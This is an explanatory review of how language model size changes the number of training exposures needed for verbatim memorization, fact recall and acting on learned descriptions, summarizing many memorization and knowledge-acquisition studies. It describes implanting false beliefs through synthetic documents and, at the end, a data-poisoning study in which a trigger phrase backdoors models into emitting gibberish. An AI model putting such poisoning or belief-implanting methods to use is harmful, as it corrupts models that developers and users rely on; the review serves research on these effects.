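# How model size changes the number of exposures a language model needs to learn from text

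## What counts as an exposure, and what counts as having learned?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training documents. A single exposure to a statement usually changes the model only slightly, so it needs several before it can repeat the statement, answer questions about it or act on it. The number it needs depends partly on the model's size. Researchers study this dependence under several names, including memorization, knowledge acquisition and out-of-context reasoning. Those in each area count exposures and test learning differently, so their numbers can't be meaningfully compared until it is clear what they counted and how they tested.

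### Training, updates and epochs

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a document. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Model size is the number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. Each round of adjustment is called an update and uses a whole batch of text. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

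Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a very large general corpus, most of it web text. Continued pretraining applies the same next-word training to new documents after pretraining. Fine-tuning is a looser term for any further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often example conversations. The terms overlap. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses "fine-tuning" for next-word training on thousands of machine-written documents that, for example, treat the bear as the world's best-loved animal, which is effectively continued pretraining. This method is usually called synthetic document fine-tuning. It trains a model on many machine-written documents that state or presuppose chosen facts, so that the model treats them as true or acts on them.

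### Counting exposures

An exposure is one training update that includes a given text or a given fact. It matters which is counted, because the two counts can differ by orders of magnitude. If a model trains once on a press release that states five times that a new chatbot answers in German, the press release has one exposure. The fact probably also has one, because its five mentions probably fall within the same update. If the model instead trains once on each of a thousand different news articles that mention the fact, the fact has up to a thousand exposures, although each article has only one.

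Real experiments are just as ambiguous. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in a 70B model, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They had another model write and revise 40,000 documents supporting one claim, in forms such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. With eight documents per batch, and leaving aside the ordinary web text they mixed in, one epoch takes 5,000 updates. The "number of exposures" could therefore be one if it counts how often the model saw each document, 5,000 if it counts updates on the claim, or 40,000 if it counts documents supporting the claim.

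For this reason, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, distinguished exposures from passes over the data. They trained models on biographies of invented people and counted how many times each piece of knowledge, such as one person's birthday, appeared in training. A thousand exposures took 1,000 passes when each person had a single fixed biography, but only 25 when each had forty rewritten biographies.

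Most published exposure counts measure copies or mentions, not updates. The distinction matters little when the copies are scattered through a huge shuffled corpus, but it matters a lot in fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, where every document in a batch may contain the same fact.

Researchers don't control how often a passage or fact appears in a web-scale corpus, so they have to estimate it, and their estimates err in predictable directions. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up the exact number of times that sentences from well-known novels occur in two public training corpora. One sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in one corpus and about ten times in the other. Such a count is a lower bound, because it misses copies that differ by even a curly quotation mark or a line break. Counts of facts can instead be too high.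 Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted a sentence as stating a fact if it named both of the things that the fact connects, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. This includes some sentences that don't state the connection, though it also misses facts spread over two sentences. Counting every mention of the aircraft alone would inflate the figure much further, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) offers this as a possible reason why studies of natural text find slower learning than studies with planted facts. Estimates of the exposures needed therefore tend to be too low when based on exact copies and too high when based on mentions of a name.

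### Three tests of learning

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented a chatbot called Pangolin, made by the fictitious company Latent AI, to test whether models act on descriptions. Pangolin is a good example for all three tests. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers every question in German."

Verbatim recall is the ability to reproduce the exact words. Given "The Pangolin chatbot answers every", the model passes if it continues "question in German". *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, always choosing its most probable next token, produces *s* when given some *k*-token string that directly precedes *s* in the training data. In the paper's experiments, *s* was 50 tokens long, and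 a single wrong token meant failure. The score also depends on the length of the prompt. The same 6B model reproduced 33% of test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. (The paper also mentions a privacy metric called "exposure", which is unrelated to the count defined above.)

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, used a far more lenient measure, the share of tokens in the training text that the model's top guess gets right when it is given the true preceding text. A model that guesses 90% of tokens correctly will get 50 in a row right only about half a percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

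Fact recall is the ability to give a fact in answer to a question worded differently from the training text. Asked "Which language does Pangolin use?", the model should answer "German". A model can pass the verbatim test and fail this one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the example of a model that may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but be unable to answer when asked in which city Lincoln was born. Researchers measure recall by scoring free answers, by using multiple choice, or by measuring the probability that the model gives to the right word in a blank. With multiple choice, a model can be right by guessing. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their results implies that a model picks the right option about 12% of the time for facts that their matching procedure never found in the corpus.

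The remaining test is whether the model acts on the description. The prompt might be a question about how Latent AI's chatbot would respond to "What's the weather like today?", and the model passes if it replies in German. The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so the model has to combine two facts from training, that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, and then reply in German without having been trained on any example of doing so.

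This is a case of out-of-context reasoning: using information learned in training to reach a conclusion or choose a behavior when neither the information nor the reasoning steps are in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that names, without writing out any steps, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model first writes down the year and then looks for the winner, the reasoning is in context. Likewise, almost any current chatbot will answer in German if a user types "You are Pangolin, and you answer in German" into the prompt. The chatbot needs to read that instruction only once, but the effect ends with the conversation, whereas learning in training changes the parameters and usually takes many encounters. How quickly models pick things up from a prompt is therefore weak evidence of how many exposures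 they need in training.

A model can recall a fact without acting on it, so a test of recall can't replace a test of behavior. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, describes models that answered direct questions about an implanted fact well but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude models on documents about the company's constitution, which describes the character Claude should have. They worried that a model might learn to recite the text without behaving accordingly, but the models that recalled the constitution better also behaved better in a test that tempted them to blackmail someone.

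### Repetition and rewording

A thousand exposures to a fact may be a thousand copies of one sentence or a thousand different sentences. Paraphrase augmentation means training on many rewordings of a statement instead of copies of it, such as "Pangolin replies in German, whatever the question" and "Ask Pangolin anything and the answer comes back in German". An auxiliary view presents the same content in another form, such as a page of questions and answers about Pangolin or a chapter on German-speaking chatbots.

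The case for rewording comes largely from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in 2023. They pretrained models of 124 million to 682 million parameters, small by present standards, on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of those people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on only one wording of each biography could reproduce it but scored close to zero on the questions. Accuracy rose sharply when the biographies varied in wording and sentence order. When the researchers examined the networks' internals, they found that models trained on varied text linked facts such as a birthday or an employer to the person's name, which let the models retrieve those facts when asked about the person. Models trained on one fixed wording stored the information across the other words of the biography.

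How much diversity matters also depends on the test. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only their diversity. Greater diversity made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in tasks and estimates that depended on it indirectly.

### Log probability and the gain per exposure

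Pass-or-fail tests miss some progress, because a model can still answer wrongly after its probability for the right answer has risen a hundredfold. Researchers therefore often track the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A rise of one nat means the right answer has become about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a model, before training, gives "German" a probability of 0.001 as the next word after "Pangolin answers in". To raise that probability to one half, training must increase its natural logarithm from about −6.9 to about −0.7, a gain of 6.2 nats. If each exposure adds 0.2 nats and none of the gain is lost between exposures, the model needs about 31 exposures, compared with about 16 if each adds 0.4 nats. Doubling the amount each exposure adds, called the gain per exposure, halves the number of exposures needed.

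Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this gain directly. They resumed the pretraining of existing models, slipped passages about fictional entities into the batches, and recorded the log probability of the right answer just before the update and at its highest point within the next 50 updates:

gain = log probability at the peak − log probability before the update

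The researchers measured the peak gain because the training procedure spreads the effect of a batch over several updates. The gain was largest when the test sentence repeated the training text, smaller when it reworded that text, and smallest when the answer required combining several sentences.

However, the gain from each exposure fades before the next one. Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that survives falls by a roughly constant amount each time the number of elapsed updates doubles. They infer that if exposures are too far apart, each gain vanishes before the next exposure and the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the gain per exposure went up, but so did the rate of forgetting. Ten exposures in a short fine-tuning run are therefore quite different from ten spread across a long pretraining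 run.

### The exposure threshold

The exposure threshold is the smallest number of exposures after which a model of a given size reaches a chosen score on a chosen test. We can write it as *T*(*N*, *s*, test, wording), where *N* is the number of parameters and *s* is the target score. Tirumala and colleagues introduced an earlier measure, *T*(*N*, *τ*), the number of times a model with *N* parameters must see each training example before it has memorized a share *τ* of the data. For fact recall and action, we also need to specify the test and the variety of wording, because both can change the threshold substantially.

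The number of exposures a model needs depends heavily on the target score. For a Llama-type model with 360 million parameters, the fitted curve of Christoph and colleagues puts the chance of a correct answer after *x* sentences that state the fact at 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^0.12. On that curve the model reaches 50% after about 110 sentences and 60% after about 710, so a researcher who chose the higher target would report a threshold about six times as high for the same model. If accuracy levels off below the target, no number of exposures is enough. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the accuracy of 360M models on planted facts climbed steeply over the first 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000 exposures.

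Christoph and colleagues doubt that a model learns a fact at a definite moment. A model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, or infer the answer from neighboring facts. This is a good reason to treat a threshold for learning as a point the researcher picks on a smooth curve, averaged over many facts. Such a threshold still allows a fair comparison between a small model and a large one if everything except size stays the same.

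### The practical question

People who teach a model facts or a character through written descriptions must decide how many documents to produce and how much to vary them. Slocum and colleagues found that their 70B model typically began to side with an implanted claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Apollo Research settled on about 9,600 longer documents for models of 20B and 120B. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used 41 million tokens of documents to teach 32B models the principles behind their intended behavior. These amounts worked, but nobody derived them from a measured relation between model size and exposures. Most controlled experiments that vary the number of exposures or the wording use models with well under a billion parameters, far smaller than the models developers want to teach. Kutasov and colleagues, who apply such training to Anthropic's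 production models, write that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

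## Do larger models memorize exact text after fewer repetitions?

Larger models generally need fewer repetitions before they can reproduce a text word for word. Almost all controlled comparisons of models up to about 13B parameters show this. The size of the reduction is harder to pin down because it depends on how strict the test is, how far apart the repetitions are, and where in a passage the test prompt begins. Nobody appears to have measured it at 70B in a model trained without safeguards against memorization.

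### Repeated passes over one dataset

In 2022, Tirumala and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, in repeated passes over WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. Each pass shows the model every text once more, so their threshold *T*(*N*, *τ*) is the number of passes a model with *N* parameters needs to predict a share *τ* of the tokens correctly.

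At *τ* = 0.9, *T* fell with each increase in model size. At *τ* = 0.4, it barely changed, because models of every size reached that target within the first few passes. Between these values, the decline in *T* with model size became gradually steeper as *τ* rose. This is probably because any reasonable model can guess many words of an encyclopedia article from grammar and topic. Low targets mostly test this general skill, and only high targets require the model to remember words it couldn't have guessed.

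The pattern partly reversed in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words (here, 15% of the text) from the context on both sides. Below a target of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, *T* no longer fell steadily with size, and smaller models memorized faster at first, but above it larger models were faster again. The reversal disappeared on the much larger RoBERTa corpus, which has about 39 billion tokens. Repeated passes over that much text were impractical, so the researchers counted training updates until the model predicted a given share of the current batch correctly. This count reflects general skill at prediction as well as memory, because most of the text in each batch is new to the model.

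Neither learning rate nor overfitting fully explains the main result. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, differed between model sizes, and a higher rate could speed up memorization by itself. But when the researchers trained different sizes at the same rate, the larger models still reached 90% memorization sooner. Larger models had also generally memorized more of the training text before overfitting began, which is the stage at which further training makes a model worse on new text.

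To test forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues also took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of new text, then went back to the usual data and tracked the share of the batch's tokens that the model still guessed correctly. The share dropped quickly, then leveled off at a higher value in larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less. However, part of the difference could arise because a larger model would guess more of this text correctly even if it had never trained on it.

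### Copies scattered through a web corpus

In ordinary pretraining, the copies of a passage are scattered among billions of other texts. Carlini and colleagues studied this case with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on an 825-gigabyte public corpus called the Pile. They picked passages that appeared from two to about 900 times in the corpus and checked whether each model could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages a model could reproduce rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The share also rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of copies doubled.

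These two trends imply that size can substitute for repetition. Suppose they simply add up:

extractable share = *a* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *d*

where *d* is the number of copies. To keep the share fixed as *N* grows, *d* must shrink in proportion to *N*^(−*b*/*c*), so every doubling of model size cuts the number of copies needed by the same factor. The formula ignores any interaction between size and repetition, but later experiments with inserted text roughly fit this pattern.

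A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable enough. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of that 6% consisted of number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. So larger GPT-Neo models had stored more of the text. But exact completion is still an imperfect sign of memory. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 sequences that a 1B-parameter model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed a significant fraction of them.

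Model size made much less difference on passages drawn at random from the Pile, most of which have few copies. Given 950 tokens of context, the 6B model completed 7% of these passages and the 125M model completed 4%.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other model families, larger models again memorized more, but more repetition did not always lead to more memorization. T5 models, which are masked models with up to 11B parameters, memorized far less overall. The 3B version reproduced 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 models also reproduced sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. Removing duplicates from the training data cut memorization by a factor of three for sequences with fewer than 35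 copies, but didn't help for those with more than about 100, probably because the removal procedure missed some near-copies.

The OPT models, tested at up to 66B parameters, showed the same trend with size but reproduced far less text. Even the 66B model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and replaced part of the data, so a passage with a hundred copies in the Pile may have had one copy in OPT's training data, or none. The result therefore can't show how many repetitions a 66B model needs to memorize a passage, but it does show that size alone can't predict how much a model will recite.

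Larger models also reproduce rarer text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted all the text from the Pile that the Pythia models, another open family, could reproduce. They set aside passages with at least six copies and passages that follow a simple template, such as counting upward. The remaining passages made up 4.5% of the memorized text in the 70M model and 11.3% in the 12B model, and the total amount of memorized text also grew. Much of this remaining text was legal or religious, and such text tends to exist in many slightly different versions, so the models were probably exposed to it more often than the number of exact copies indicates. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) concludes from this and later work that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition, and that apparent cases of memorization after one exposure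 are often reconstructions of templates or common patterns.

### Books inserted at set frequencies

Inserting passages a known number of times avoids most of these counting problems. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the text came from public-domain books, and the rest was educational web text. They inserted the book passages, each 8,192 tokens long, in groups of 500, and every group had its own exact number of exposures between 1 and 128.

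They then gave each model the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it produced with the original. Their main score, Rouge-L, is the share of the original tokens that also appear in the model's output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. The models reached "substantial" recall after about 64 exposures at 1B, 32 at 3B and 16 at 8B. The researchers judged this from a chart of the scores and didn't name a cutoff.

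The results differ on a stricter test. The table shows the longest continuation that each model reproduced without error after a 50-token prompt, and how many of the 500 passages it reproduced to that length.

| Exposures | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 passages) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
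| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

The thresholds for reproducing one 5,000-token continuation perfectly are again 64, 32 and 16 exposures. After 128 exposures, however, the 8B model recites about half of the passages in full, while the 3B model recites far fewer. The gap between the 3B and 8B models is therefore much wider than a halving of the threshold suggests.

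Size may not explain all of that gap, because the 8B model was also trained with a lower learning rate, stronger weight decay (which keeps parameters small) and a shorter warm-up period at the start of training than the two smaller models.

The advantage of size also depends on where in the training passage the test prompt starts. All of the results above come from prompts taken from the beginning of a passage, which was also the beginning of the model's context window, the text it processes at once. When the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens later, recall dropped sharply at every size, and the 3B model did slightly better than the 8B model. Larger training batches also increased recall of frequently repeated passages in 1B models trained on the same total amount of text.

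*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across a wider range of texts. The researchers randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of 1B and 8B models. The 8B model memorized more on every task at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable after fewer copies. The number of copies needed again depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages, one version of the 8B model gave measurably higher probability to text with four copies, but exact recall didn't rise until 16. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 1B model memorized less than a 3B model and reproduced too few passages exactly for a stable comparison.

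Wei and colleagues also found that a larger corpus weakens the effect of each copy. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion tokens that contained the same passages the same number of times. The copies in the larger corpus are five times as far apart, which leaves more time for forgetting. Similarly, when the researchers put all the copies into the first quarter of training, the finished 1B model had not memorized them. A threshold such as 16 exposures at 8B therefore holds only for a particular amount of training text. Since developers usually train their largest models on far more text than these experiments used, greater spacing may cancel some of the advantage of size.

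### The extrapolation to 70B

Xu and colleagues extrapolate from their three thresholds that a 70B model without safeguards might memorize a passage after two or three exposures. The estimate is plausible, but three thresholds are very little evidence. Going from 1B to 8B cut the threshold by a factor of four. If the threshold keeps falling as the same power of model size, a 70B model would need about four exposures.

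The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. The experiment used exposure counts that were powers of two, so a threshold of 64 means only that recall became substantial somewhere between 32 and 64 exposures, and a threshold of 16 means between 8 and 16. The real drop from 1B to 8B could be anything from twofold to eightfold. At 70B, the threshold would be about eight exposures if the twofold trend continued, or about one if the eightfold trend did. Both estimates assume that the trend holds over another ninefold increase in size, with a similar amount of training text.

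*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a pair of open Swiss models with 8B and 70B parameters, does not settle the question, because both models trained with Goldfish loss, a method designed to prevent recitation. The developers inserted book passages up to 128 times in the training data, and neither model recited them. Scores stayed close to 0.18 at every exposure count, about the same as for unrelated text. Goldfish loss leaves about 2% of tokens out of the training objective and picks them according to the 50 tokens before them, so every identical copy of a passage has the same gaps. The model is never trained to predict the missing tokens, and its recitation tends to diverge from the passage when it reaches one.

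The result is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary 70B model would behave. Xu and colleagues had already found that after 128 exposures, their ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the version with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The Apertus models also trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as much text as the models in that experiment, so the copies were much further apart. The 22 of 10,672 passages that the Apertus models did recite well were all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These works appear all over the web with different line breaks, which change which tokens Goldfish loss skips, so the models can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

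### What a single exposure leaves behind

A model that can't recite a text may still retain a trace of it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this trace in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of its training and replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They then compared the result with the institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order.

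The researchers matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose by coin flip which of the two went into the training data. They then measured how much more probable each document had become compared with the institute's run, and subtracted the left-out document's gain from its partner's. Among 4,832 pairs of unseen documents, one exposure raised the log probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

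This effect is clear on average, but tiny. A gain of 0.0221 nats makes each token about 2% more probable. Over 50 tokens, this adds up to 1.1 nats, which makes the whole sequence about three times as likely. But after one exposure, Xu and colleagues' 1B model gave the tokens of a book passage a typical probability of about 1 in 26. At that rate, the chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is around 1 in 10^71, so a user couldn't notice if it tripled.

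Repeating a passage improves a model's predictions of it well before the model can recall it. Banaei and colleagues found that this gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 0.73 nats per token after 32 copies. Xu and colleagues' 1B model gained about as much between its first and eighth exposure to a passage, but its recall score was still no better than for unrelated text. By 64 exposures, the gain was about 3.1 nats per token and the recall score was 0.52. The two studies used different texts and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recall at 1B requires a gain more than a hundred times as large as the gain from a single exposure.

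A gain of that size does not always lead to verbatim recall. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues placed the repeated passages 4,000 tokens into the context window, after unrelated text that changed with each copy. Their 8B model again gained about 3.1 nats per token between 1 and 128 exposures. But it started from a lower level, and ended at a typical probability of 28% for the correct next token. Its recall score never rose above that of unrelated text. To recite a passage, a model has to rank the right token first at nearly every step, because each wrong token becomes part of the text it continues from.

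The effect of training on a document is also too small to show reliably whether that document was in the training data. Even with the institute's run for comparison, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. The effect varied between documents by more than its average size. Held-out scientific papers also gained 0.042 nats per token just because the model had trained on other papers, nearly twice the gain from being in the training data. Documents inserted early in the run kept at most about a fifth of their initial gain by the end.

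Banaei and colleagues tested only one model size, so their study can't show whether a single exposure leaves more behind in a larger model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, had compared sizes with a similar measure in the Pythia models:

memorization = change in log probability of the trained text − change in log probability of held-out text over the same period

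The subtraction removes most of the general skill at prediction that complicates Tirumala and colleagues' result on forgetting. Even so, Lesci and colleagues found that training on a text had a stronger and longer-lasting effect in larger models. The effect followed a similar enough course across sizes that they could predict memorization in larger models from smaller ones. If gains keep adding up with each copy, as they did in OLMo 2, a larger and longer-lasting gain per exposure would by itself reduce the number of repetitions needed for recall.

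## Do larger models learn facts from fewer mentions?

Most evidence from tests that reword facts, instead of using the exact training text, indicates that larger models learn more from each exposure and do better on facts that seldom appear in their training text. The main exception is an unusually large experiment in which the number of planted documents needed to teach a simple association did not fall as model size increased from 600M to 13B parameters.

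### What one exposure adds

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 fictional passages in the style of Wikipedia, about things such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed training two of the first OLMo models, with 1B and 7B parameters, from saved versions. Each update covered about 4 million tokens, nearly all from the models' usual training text. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, once every 100 updates. Another 40 appeared ten times, worded differently each time, and the last 40 appeared once. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 updates.

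For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 test sentences that end in a name or short phrase, and measured the log probability the model gave that ending. Five sentences came straight from the passage, including one about Mars undergoing political reform "under Zorgon's leadership". Five more reworded those sentences but kept the endings. The last five required the model to combine separate parts of the passage, for example to name the moon that the government had sought closer ties with. The reworded sentences come closest to a test of fact recall, although the model only has to complete a statement, and the researchers did not check whether it would produce the answer itself.

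The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, whether passages were repeated word for word, reworded or shown only once. For this comparison, the researchers set the 1B model's starting learning rate to match the 7B model's. The first exposure added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts.

Models saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained about the same from each exposure. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which might have hidden a benefit from more pretraining, so the researchers also trained the three 7B versions at one fixed rate and again found no benefit. The 1B model saved earliest behaved erratically, which may mean that models need a minimum amount of pretraining before they learn facts steadily, and that smaller models need more. Past that point, a larger model learns more from each mention, while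 longer training only adds more mentions.

### How fast the gain fades

To track forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain survived *t* updates after the last peak:

retained share = (log probability at time *t* − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

This share fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of *t*:

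*R*(*t*) ≈ *a* log₁₀(*τ* / *t*)

Here *a* is the share of the gain lost with every tenfold increase in elapsed time, and *τ* is the time at which none of the gain remains. The models saved after about 500 billion tokens were shown ten identical copies of a text and then tested on reworded sentences. In this test, *a* was 0.25 for the 7B model and 0.22 for the 1B model, so they forgot at similar rates, but the 7B model had more left at any given time. On the fitted lines, the 7B model kept about a third of its gain after 1,000 updates, while the 1B model kept about a fifth.

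The lines reach zero after about 95 billion tokens at 7B and 39 billion at 1B. Both figures are extrapolations, because the researchers followed the fading for only about 6 billion tokens. They call the decline a power law, but a true power law approaches zero without reaching it, and this difference matters for very rare facts.

Suppose a fact turns up once every Δ updates, each mention adds a gain *g*, and the gains add up and fade independently. Just before the next mention, the model still has

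remaining gain ≈ *g* × [*R*(Δ) + *R*(2Δ) + *R*(3Δ) + …]

where every term beyond *τ* counts as zero. If Δ is longer than *τ*, all the terms are zero, and the model never learns the fact. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold and offer it as a reason why models know so little about obscure subjects. If the decline is really a power law, rare facts would build up very slowly instead of not at all.

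If Δ is shorter than *τ*, the total still stops growing once the oldest mentions have faded, and it levels off at a height roughly proportional to *g* × *τ*/Δ. In a long training run, the number of mentions per billion tokens would therefore matter more than the total number. The larger model has both a larger *g* and a longer *τ*, so its total levels off higher. In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, for example, a fact would need about 16 evenly spaced mentions at 7B and about 39 at 1B for any effect of one mention to last until the next, and many more for the model to recall it.

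These limits also depend on batch size. When the researchers cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the zero point for the 7B model dropped from about 95 billion tokens to 3 billion, but the number of updates needed to reach it only fell by about half, from about 23,000 to 12,000. Most of the drop in tokens occurs because each update uses less text when batches are smaller.

### Rare facts in real training text

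If larger models gain more from each mention and keep it longer, they should know more of the facts that real text rarely mentions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of training documents from which they could have learned the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo (up to 20B parameters) and BLOOM (560M to 176B).

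Every model was more accurate when more documents were relevant to the question. The 176B BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. Larger models were also more accurate, on common facts as well as rare ones. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the 176B model was over four times as accurate as the 560M model.

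On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10^15, for competitive accuracy on rare facts. Even that is nearly 6,000 times the size of the largest model they tested, so neither figure works as a forecast, but the estimate does show how slowly BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts improved with model size. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, concludes that larger scale has improved average performance but that failures on rare knowledge persist.

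Christoph and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison at a much smaller scale. They trained eight models once each on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with the same settings. The models were a smaller and a larger version of each of four network designs. The table shows each model's multiple-choice accuracy on rarer facts (found in fewer than 1,024 sentences) and on frequent ones. The last column gives the number of sentences a fact must appear in for the model to reach 50% accuracy, estimated from the curve they fitted to that model.

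| Design | Model size | Rarer facts | Frequent facts | Sentences needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209M → 355M | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% | 840 → 320 |
| Llama | 208M → 360M | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% | 240 → 110 |
| xLSTM | 247M → 406M | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% | 710 → 280 |
| Mamba2 | 172M → 432M | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% | 660 → 210 |

The larger version did better on rarer facts in all four designs, by two to four percentage points. On frequent facts, it did better in two designs and worse in the other two, probably because those facts appeared often enough for even the small models to learn them. The fitted curves imply that the larger versions need less than half as many sentences. This estimate is rough, because the curve for the larger Llama model gives 78% accuracy at 100,000 sentences, although the model scored 85% on all facts found in at least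 1,024 sentences.

Network design mattered about as much as size in this range. The 208M Llama model beat the 355M GPT-2 model and the 406M xLSTM model on rarer facts. Christoph and colleagues leave open whether the advantage of size continues above 1B parameters.

Neither of these observational studies can show that a larger model needs fewer mentions to learn the same fact, because a larger model may just guess better. It might, for instance, infer a person's birthplace from their surname without having retained any mention of it. The counts are also crude, since Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful.

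Questions about rare facts might also be harder for reasons other than the facts' rarity. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This shows only that those questions were easy to answer by reading.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence of a causal link between mentions and recall. The researchers trained a 4.8B model, then retrained it without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The experiment covered only one model size. To measure the effect of size, researchers have to vary the number of mentions in models of several sizes. Wei and colleagues did this with biographies and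 trivia questions, and their 8B model learned more than their 1B model from the same number of copies.

### A constant number of planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such advantage for larger models. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behavior. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this association writes normally until it sees the trigger, then produces gibberish.

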